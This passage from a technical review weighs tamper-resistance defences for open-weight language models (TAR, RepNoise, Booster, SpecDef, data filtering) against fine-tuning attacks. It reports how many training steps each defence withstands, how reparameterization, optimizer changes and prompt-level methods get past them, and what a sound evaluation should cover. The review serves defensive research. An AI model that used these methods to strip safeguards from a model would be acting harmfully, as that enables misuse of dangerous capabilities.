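| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO+SAM | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
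| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR appears to resist the attack almost completely, with accuracy rising by less than two points in 510 steps. At ten times that rate, the attack takes about 66 steps against TAR and about 30 against RepNoise, compared with 20 against the undefended model. TAR therefore makes the attack about 3.3 times as long, and RepNoise makes it 1.5 times as long.

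An attacker would pick the fastest learning rate for each model. The attack then takes 10 steps without a defence, 20 with ELM, 23 with RMU, 30 with RepNoise and 66 with TAR. TAR makes the attack between six and seven times longer, but this adds only 56 training steps, which is very little extra work for an attacker.

Some of these steps measure ordinary learning rather than the removal of a defence, because the undefended model started at 48.2% and an attacker had to improve on it to reach 60%. The averages can also hide large differences between runs. GradDiff's average of 223 steps has a standard deviation of 248, which is what one run at the 510-step limit and two runs of 80 steps would give.

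The comparison is only partly independent. Rosati and colleagues propose a rival defence, SpecDef, and four of the paper's authors also helped create RepNoise. They have a motive to make older methods look weak, although with RepNoise some of them are criticising their own work. They also tested some defences outside the settings they were designed for. Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and RepNoise's designers tested it mainly on refusals in Llama 2. Better-tuned versions might have lasted longer. But protection collapsed at higher learning rates in every row where it had held at the lowest rate, so poor tuning of one or two defences can't explain the result.

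### A search for the worst attack

Designers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of attack steps. A review by Casper and colleagues found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them (cited in Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *TAMPERBENCH*, the benchmark Hossain, Kowal and colleagues released in February 2026, replaces a fixed attack with an automatic search.

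Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tested with the weights their designers had published. The nine attacks included fine-tuning on harmless data, several kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data, and one method that perturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack.

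The testers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. The search kept the most harmful result among those that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth of its starting value. Without this limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model damaged that badly may comply with harmful requests but be of little use to an attacker.

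All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training with techniques for getting around refusals, was usually the most damaging method and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so attackers could do nearly as much damage with a standard method.

Of the five defences, only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case score, from 0.88 to about 0.76. CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful and harmless text differently, scored 0.87. It helped more against harmless fine-tuning, where it lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26. The other three defences did not generally reduce harmfulness. One of them, latent adversarial training (LAT), shares an author with the benchmark.

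TAR led, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of the difference came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Some of TAR's lead may therefore come from the model writing less specific or convincing answers, which also lowers the StrongREJECT score.

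Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, used a different measure and found a similar problem. They tested eleven models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks and multiplied each model's error rate on biosecurity questions by its accuracy on general questions. TAR came last, below the undefended models. Its average error rate on the biosecurity questions was 91.7%. Random guessing among four choices would give 75%, so the model was probably often failing to produce a valid answer. LAT scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, but with only 100 questions per benchmark, this difference is too small to be meaningful.

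Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion weights, using the designers' recommended settings. Booster, CRL and two other defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 10% on the Llama models, and average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

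Some of these defences were meant for weaker attacks, so the team also tuned and tested the defences against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Booster then lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Booster can therefore be useful to a provider who limits training and filters out most harmful data, but its effect depends heavily on the model.

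### Why two papers disagree about Booster

Published scores for Booster differ widely even on what looks like the same test. After fine-tuning on GSM8K mixed with harmful examples, its harmful score is 9.06% in the paper that introduced BECON and 71.50% in the paper that introduced Safety Bottleneck Regularization.

| | *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | *Safety Anchor* |
|---|---|---|
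| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Training examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share | 20% | 10% |
| Harmful score, no defence | 23.94% | 71.10% |
| Harmful score, Booster | 9.06% | 71.50% |
| GSM8K accuracy, no defence | 10.90% | 82.80% |

The share of harmful data can't explain the gap, because the test with less harmful data produced the higher score. When the shares match at 10%, the gap is even larger, since Booster's score on Llama-2-7B falls to 2.91%. The number of passes probably can't explain it either. *Safety Anchor* and *Antibody* both used 20, and *Antibody*'s baseline scores match those in the BECON paper to two decimal places.

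Much of the gap exists even without Booster. With 10% harmful data, undefended Llama 2 reached a harmful score of 15.59% and undefended Llama 3.1 reached 71.10%. Llama 3.1 learned the harmful behaviour far more readily in these tests, though differences in the earlier safety training or the fine-tuning settings may have contributed. The learning rates, for example, may have differed. *Safety Anchor* used 10⁻⁵, but the main text of *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* gives no rate for its hosted tests.

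Booster cut the harmful score by 81% compared with no defence on Llama 2 when 10% of the data was harmful, but it made no difference on Llama 3.1. A more vulnerable starting model doesn't fully explain this gap. The attack on Llama 3.1 may also have been effectively stronger. Booster's protection weakened under stronger attacks in the BECON paper's hosted tests on Llama 2, where it cut the harmful score by 84% when 5% of the data was harmful but by only 52% when 25% was.

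Another possibility is that Booster's settings did not suit the newer model. *Safety Anchor* used the officially recommended settings, which may transfer poorly between models. Even in the BECON paper, Booster cut the harmful score on GSM8K by 85% for Qwen2-7B but only 31% for Gemma2-9B. Hossain and colleagues also found that Booster did much better on Qwen3-8B than on Llama-3-8B, even after they had tuned it.

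Both papers propose competing defences, so neither provides a neutral test of Booster. Running both models with the same code, learning rate and safety training would show how much of the gap between their scores comes from the model. For now, it is hard to predict from either score how Booster would perform on a third model.

### Removing the knowledge before training

All the defences so far try to make it harder to bring back something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, so an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover it.

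Rosati and colleagues included the model with the strongest filter in their comparison. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, an attack raised its accuracy only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 steps, whereas none of the other older defences lasted beyond about 70 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the filtered model lasted 126 steps, nearly twice as long as TAR. But it had the highest accuracy of all the protected models before the attack, so it would have ranked last in a test at release, even though it was the hardest of them to retrain.

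The size of the filtered model's advantage is uncertain. The unfiltered version learned almost nothing at learning rates below 10⁻⁵, so the filtered model's strong result at 10⁻⁵ may partly be due to slow learning at that rate. Comparing the two versions at both rates would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the learning rate. A 126-step attack also still takes very little compute.

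Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper wrote both papers, but their review also lists failures. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. Another team found that it didn't work on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. It may also be unsuitable for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Developers who mainly want their models to keep refusing harmful requests therefore can't replace an anchoring defence with a filter.

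### What a sound test must vary and report

When the outcome of an attack depends on chance, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a defence works. At the 95% confidence level, five failures in a row are compatible with an attack that works 45% of the time, and three failures with one that works 63% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 10% or more at the same confidence level takes 29 failures in a row.

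Testers should keep raising the learning rate until the attack becomes unstable, because stopping while the defence still holds leaves out the attacker's best options. They also need to vary the warm-up, the optimizer and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The training data should include harmful examples from a source the defender never used, harmless examples, and mixtures of the two.

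Testing every combination takes a lot of compute. The main comparison by Hossain and colleagues involved 21 models, nine attacks and 40 settings, or 7,560 trials. Studying how a defence works can narrow the search. Qi and colleagues found their most reliable attack on TAR after they noticed that the loss jumped during the first steps and chose a warm-up to prevent it. Tests of any new defence should include at least one attack designed by studying how that defence works.

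Testers should also run the same attacks on an undefended model, since TAR's 66 steps are hard to interpret without the undefended model's 10 for comparison. For knowledge tests, the accuracy threshold for success should depend on the model's accuracy before the defence was applied. Testers should also measure general ability before and after the attack.

Averages over many attacks can be especially misleading. If one attack raises accuracy to 65% and 27 others leave it at 25%, the average is only 26.4%, even though the defence has failed. Qi and colleagues counted 28 biosecurity attacks in the TAR paper, 20 of which used the same basic method and dataset with different settings. Adding more weak variants would have lowered the average further without making the model safer. Papers should therefore report the most successful attack, how many attempts it took to find, and how much the results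 varied.

Even thorough fine-tuning tests support only a limited claim, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that they leave out attackers who change only prompts or activations. Qi and colleagues suggest stating the limits openly, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim for TAR might be that it lengthened the shortest successful biosecurity attack from 10 steps to 66 on Llama 3.1, across five learning rates with AdamW.

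## The security argument, premise by premise

A result such as 66 steps instead of 10 covers only the attacks that somebody ran. A developer who wants to release a potentially dangerous model needs a broader conclusion, that attackers won't get the harmful ability out of it. Papers on anchoring defences seldom spell out how to get there, but the argument seems to need five premises:

1. An attacker who wants the harmful ability has to train from the released weights.
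2. The defence also slows training on data and objectives that the defender never saw.
3. The attacker can't cheaply restore fast training by changing the optimizer or the model's parameterization, meaning the way its weights encode what it computes.
4. The remaining delay costs more than the attacker will pay, or more than using an unprotected model.
5. Ordinary users can still use and train the model.

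The argument that the defence stops the attacker fails if any of premises 1 to 4 is false. Premise 5 is the reason for releasing the weights at all.

### Getting the ability without training

An attacker who only wants to get past refusals often doesn't need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used methods that involve no fine-tuning to attack models defended with TAR or SEAM. The success rate of harmful requests rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Slowing down training doesn't remove the model's existing knowledge, so an attacker can look for another way to reach it.

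A developer can respond by adding more defences. Kuo and colleagues propose an extra training objective that works alongside TAR or SEAM and lowers these success rates by 10% to 20%. An attack that had worked nine times out of ten would still work most of the time. Wang and colleagues tested longer refusals, which helped more but didn't stop such attacks either.

Removing the knowledge goes further, because then no prompt can bring it out. But an attacker may be able to supply the missing material in the prompt, since a model can read about a subject it never learned. How much this helps the attacker depends on whether they can find the material and whether the model understands the field well enough to fill gaps and catch mistakes. Removal probably still reduces the help an attacker gets, because someone who already has the right documents needs the model less.

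Removing information also doesn't guarantee that retraining will be slow. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a tiny model that receives x, which is either 1 or −1, and should return the same number. The model computes abx, so the attacker's loss is ½(ab − 1)². If the defender releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, but one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and makes the model perfect. If the defender releases it with a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but both gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the model. Neither release's output carries any information about the right answer, so removing that information can't by itself guarantee more than one step of resistance.

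Conversely, a model can retain information that barely affects its behaviour. Suppose a model with one weight, starting at 0, trains on one harmful example with a target of 1 or −1 and nine safe examples with a target of 0. Each step moves the weight halfway to the target. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the weight ends at about 0.001 or −0.001. The sign reveals the harmful target in both cases. But if an attacker then trains on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1, getting the loss below 0.01 takes 12 steps if that example came last and 19 if it came first. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues saw a similar trend in a small language model, which usually recovered a task faster when it had learned the task later in training.

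These results limit what a developer can promise, but removal may still slow attackers down in practice. Filtering is also harder to judge with real training data than in the tiny models, because a model may still learn from the remaining text much of what the missing ability requires.

### Data and objectives the defender never saw

Let T(A) be the number of steps that attack A takes to reach a given harmful target. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a guarantee against one specified attack from a guarantee against a family of attacks. For a family, the defender needs a lower bound on the smallest T(A), and adding an attack to the family can lower this minimum but never raise it.

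Defenders must use proxy data, which they hope resemble the attacker's. Suppose 90% of the attacker's examples resemble the defender's and have an average gradient of length 0.01, while the other 10% are of a new kind and have an average gradient of length 1. The gradient over the whole dataset then has a length between 0.091 and 0.109, about ten times what the defender measured. Since the gain from a short step grows with the square of this length, the attacker gains roughly a hundred times as much per plain gradient step as the defender would expect.

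However, harmful examples probably overlap a great deal inside the model, so their gradients may share a large component. If so, a defence that shrinks this component would also protect against examples the defender never saw. RepNoise's results support this only for new categories of harm within one dataset, since questions from another collection broke the defence.

Proxy data can therefore prove that a defence fails, or support a claim about similar data, but they can't establish that the defence will hold against every dataset an attacker might assemble. The measure of harm is also a proxy. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in three other harm scores, so a defence that looks good on one score may look worse on another.

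The attacker's data need not be harmful. Training on harmless data restored suppressed abilities in both the RepNoise and TAR models, and nobody knows how far this problem extends. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. If they can, a defender can't specify which attacks to resist just by listing harmful material.

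One way out is to make all training difficult, whatever the data, as SpecDef does, but honest users then can't train the model either.

### Cheap changes to the optimizer or the parameterization

The valley from the section on gradient descent shows how much an attacker can gain by changing coordinates. From (0, 10), plain descent with η = 0.01 needed 3,466 steps to halve the loss. If the attacker writes x as u/10 and y as 10v, and trains u and v instead, the loss becomes ½(u² + v²), a round bowl, and one step with η = 1 reaches the bottom. Nobody knows the ideal coordinates for a language model, but slow descent in one set of coordinates doesn't imply slow descent in all of them.

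In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved two theorems about what such changes can achieve against a defence like SpecDef, which raises curvature while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. One theorem applies when the inputs have a limited size and the network's fixed components, such as its activation functions, can't stretch signals much. Under these conditions, a defender can raise curvature, measured by the Hessian's largest singular value, without limit only by changing the weight matrices.

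The other theorem gives the cost of undoing this. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. An attacker can bring it down to

M^(1/k)

without changing the outputs, by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers. The number of layers therefore grows in proportion to k. If training is stable with singular values up to r, the attacker needs k = log M / log r. For M = 1,000,000 and r = 10, k is 6. A defender who squares M, to a trillion, only doubles k.

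The theorem puts an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, but it doesn't show that the attacker needs that much. Rosati and colleagues think attacks that take less effort are unlikely, but they don't prove that none exist. They also acknowledge that SpecDef doesn't conceal its changes, so an attacker who recognises them may be able to undo them more directly.

They used SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, to measure how much an attacker must enlarge a defended model to restore training. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards. Applying SpecDef to every layer increased its size to 876 million weights. When SpecDef multiplied the singular values by 100,000, the attacker had to enlarge this defended model to about 4 times its size. That rose to about 6 times for a multiplier of a million and about 10 times for ten million. The enlarged models had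 about 10 to 24 times as many weights as the original.

If the increase in model size were proportional to the logarithm of the multiplier, as the theorem suggests, a factor of 4 would have been followed by 4.8 and 5.6. Rosati and colleagues attribute the faster growth to the way even moderate singular values compound across many layers. However, the paper's figures for the strongest setting are not quite consistent. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the total reached 4.99 billion weights, both of which imply a factor of 5.7 rather than 10. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. When SpecDef had changed only one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, three extra layers were enough even at a multiplier of a billion.

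### Do the theorems cover plateaus and collapse?

Rosati and colleagues say their attack works against any open-weight method that maximizes the time needed to learn a harmful objective. This claim is broader than their theorems, because their definition covers only changes that at least approximately preserve the model's outputs and can push the largest curvature above any chosen value. Plateau defences such as RepNoise and BECON instead train the model with a new loss, which changes its outputs, and they rely at least partly on small gradients.

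An appendix to the same paper supports this narrower reading. In the defended models it examined, including RepNoise and TAR, the singular values of the weight matrices were similar to those of the original model and none exceeded about 15, so the attack that undoes SpecDef would have had no large singular values to reduce. The appendix therefore states that the framework doesn't rule out the earlier methods as a class, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also describes the result as a limit on purely spectral defences. The theorems are even less relevant to collapse defences such as CTRAP and SEAM, which don't depend on slow training.

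Plateau defences also have weaknesses. Rosati and colleagues used a mild version of SpecDef as an attack, raising the curvature of defended models without changing their outputs. Without the attack, RepNoise kept accuracy on the biosecurity questions below 60% for 510 steps. With it, accuracy passed that level in 26 steps for RepNoise and 23 for RMU. The undefended model also got there faster, in 20 steps instead of 100. TAR resisted the attack better, with an average accuracy of 51% after about 70 steps, and at least one run ruined the model. The attack may have worked much like a higher learning rate, since the results without it closely resemble those at the lowest rate in the earlier comparison.

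Changing the optimizer had mixed results. With Sophia, which estimates curvature as it trains, an attack on the TAR model succeeded in 86 steps, compared with 26 for the undefended model. AdaHessian, which also uses curvature, damaged the TAR model instead, and Muon left its accuracy near 30%. An attacker needs only one optimizer that works, so the two failures are at most evidence of partial resistance.

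### A filtered model in different coordinates

Changes of parameterization also complicate the evidence for filtering the pretraining data. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues scaled some attention weights up and others down by the same factor, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. They applied this to the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and attacked each version for 293 steps of stochastic gradient descent. The table gives accuracy on the questions used in the attack and on held-out questions, averaged over three runs, and the median number of steps until training accuracy first reached 60%.

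| Model | Steps to 60% | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap in training accuracy and made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance once one accounts for parameterization.

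That seems too strong. Held-out accuracy is the better measure of whether the model has gained a general ability, and the filtered model remained six points behind on it, although with only three runs the gap could be chance. The comparison also sets a sped-up filtered model against an unfiltered model in its original coordinates. By the paper's own reasoning, an attacker would use the fastest version of each, so those are the versions to compare.

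In a smaller, cleaner experiment, a tiny BERT model took 280 steps to recover a task after an unlearning procedure. Rescaling the model cut this to 25 without changing its outputs or internal representations. This was a single run, but both versions contained the same information, so it's hard to attribute the difference to removed knowledge.

### The precedent of obfuscated gradients

Some defences for image classifiers seemed strong because they made the attacker's gradient uninformative. Rosati and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) as showing that attackers can easily defeat defences that make gradients too noisy to estimate reliably. An attacker with an uninformative gradient may only need a better way to compute it.

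The same could be true of a defended language model. Rosati and colleagues tested this by averaging each gradient over more examples. This made little difference to most defences, so noise probably isn't the main reason they work. The exception was the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which had stayed below 60% for 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but passed that level in about 200 with the averaged gradients.

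Unlike a noisy gradient, the gradient on a plateau can be small but perfectly accurate. The precedent is still relevant, because moving slightly off a plateau may reveal a better gradient. In the tiny model with a = 0 and b = 0, plain descent never moves. If the attacker first changes both weights to 0.1, three steps with η = 1 raise the ability ab above 0.5.

### What the delay costs

An attacker pays for computing time and for the work of finding an attack that succeeds. Suppose an attack on a model with 8 billion weights uses eight GPUs, each rented at $3 an hour, and that each step takes ten seconds and a failed run lasts 510 steps. These figures are assumptions. The step counts for successful attacks come from Rosati and colleagues, who used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The number of failed runs is set at 40 because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and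 attack.

| Case | Total steps | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, one run | 20 | $1.33 |
| No defence, but each step costs ten times as much | 20 | $13.33 |
| TAR, one successful run | 66 | $4.40 |
| TAR, after 40 failed runs | 20,466 | $1,364 |

At these prices, a defence would have to withstand 15 million fine-tuning steps to cost the attacker $1 million. Even if the assumed prices are ten times too low, one successful run against TAR costs $44. The tenfold increase represents the higher cost per step of training a model that SpecDef has enlarged, and it matters little when the attack needs so few steps.

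Expertise probably costs more than computing. If a specialist spends 80 hours on the attack at $100 an hour, the total in the last row rises to about $9,400. This could discourage an attacker acting alone, but someone only has to pay it once. If a thousand people then download the modified model, the cost per user is about $9.40. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so many users only need to find a suitable model and download it.

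An attacker has a reason to break a defended model only if the ability is worth the resources this takes, and getting a similar ability elsewhere would take more. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. When an equally capable unprotected model exists, a defence does little to prevent misuse, though the defended model also adds little danger.

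The defence matters most when the protected model is clearly better than every unprotected one, which is also when attackers have the strongest reason to put resources into breaking it. It helps the defender that the protection only has to last until unprotected models are as capable. But if that takes six months, a defence that attackers can break in an afternoon provides almost no benefit.

### What ordinary users have to accept

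Some loss of quality seems common. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and SEAM generally made models worse at following harmless instructions, and TAR and BECON had also caused some loss in their designers' own tests. If the loss is noticeable, users can switch to an undefended competitor, and the defence then protects a model that few people use.

SpecDef has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It barely changes the model's answers, but Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents training on all kinds of data. They suggest that future work might restrict the effect to particular data. Their October paper also cites a later study of curvature changes that offers guarantees under specified attack assumptions. A narrower defence would be better for honest users, but it would again depend on how well the defender's data represent the attacker's.

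Keeping a model trainable also makes it harder to defend. If honest users can reach many new sets of weights by training on harmless data, an attacker can reach the same weights and start the harmful training from there. The defence must therefore hold at all of them, not just at the released weights, where the developer measured the gradient. Very few tests examine this, and the one by Li and colleagues used too weak an attack to settle the question.

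A developer could give up trainability altogether, as some definitions of a successful defence allow. People who only want to run the model would lose little, but the release would lose much of its advantage over a hosted model, keeping mainly privacy and independence from the provider.

### Safety claims and security claims

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security regime with motivated attackers. Hossain and colleagues similarly distinguish accidental tampering, where a developer weakens the safeguards while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, from malicious tampering.

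Suppose a training run has a 50% chance of removing the model's safeguards, and a defence lowers that to 10%. If a thousand honest users each train the model once, about 400 fewer end up with an unsafe model, which is a large benefit. But the defence is only a minor inconvenience to an attacker who can repeat the run with a different random seed and test the result, because they need ten attempts on average instead of two.

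A safety claim also needs weaker premises than a security claim, because honest users don't search for the most damaging data, rescale the weights or try one optimizer after another. The defence only has to survive the kinds of training they normally do. The developer still has to test this, because harmless training can undo a defence too, as it did with RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues also see a use for such defences in training that rewards a model for results, where the model may otherwise learn unsafe behaviour that earns a higher reward.

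Some attackers behave much like honest users. They download a standard training program, run it with the default settings and give up if it fails. A defence can stop them without meeting the requirements for a security claim, as long as nobody shares a working attack or a modified model.

A security claim has to cover the best attack within a stated budget. The October paper by Rosati and colleagues points out that this requires a limit on how much progress the attacker can make along every permitted training path. A gradient or curvature measured at release doesn't provide that limit, because the model's internal features change during training. Their February paper concludes that even if an attack required a substantial training budget, that would deter only people with little skill or money, not a state that wanted to develop weapons. It recommends research on hardware attestation, in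 which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets users compute permitted results without access to everything behind them. Both would restrict what an attacker can do with the weights, so they wouldn't depend on gradient descent being slow.
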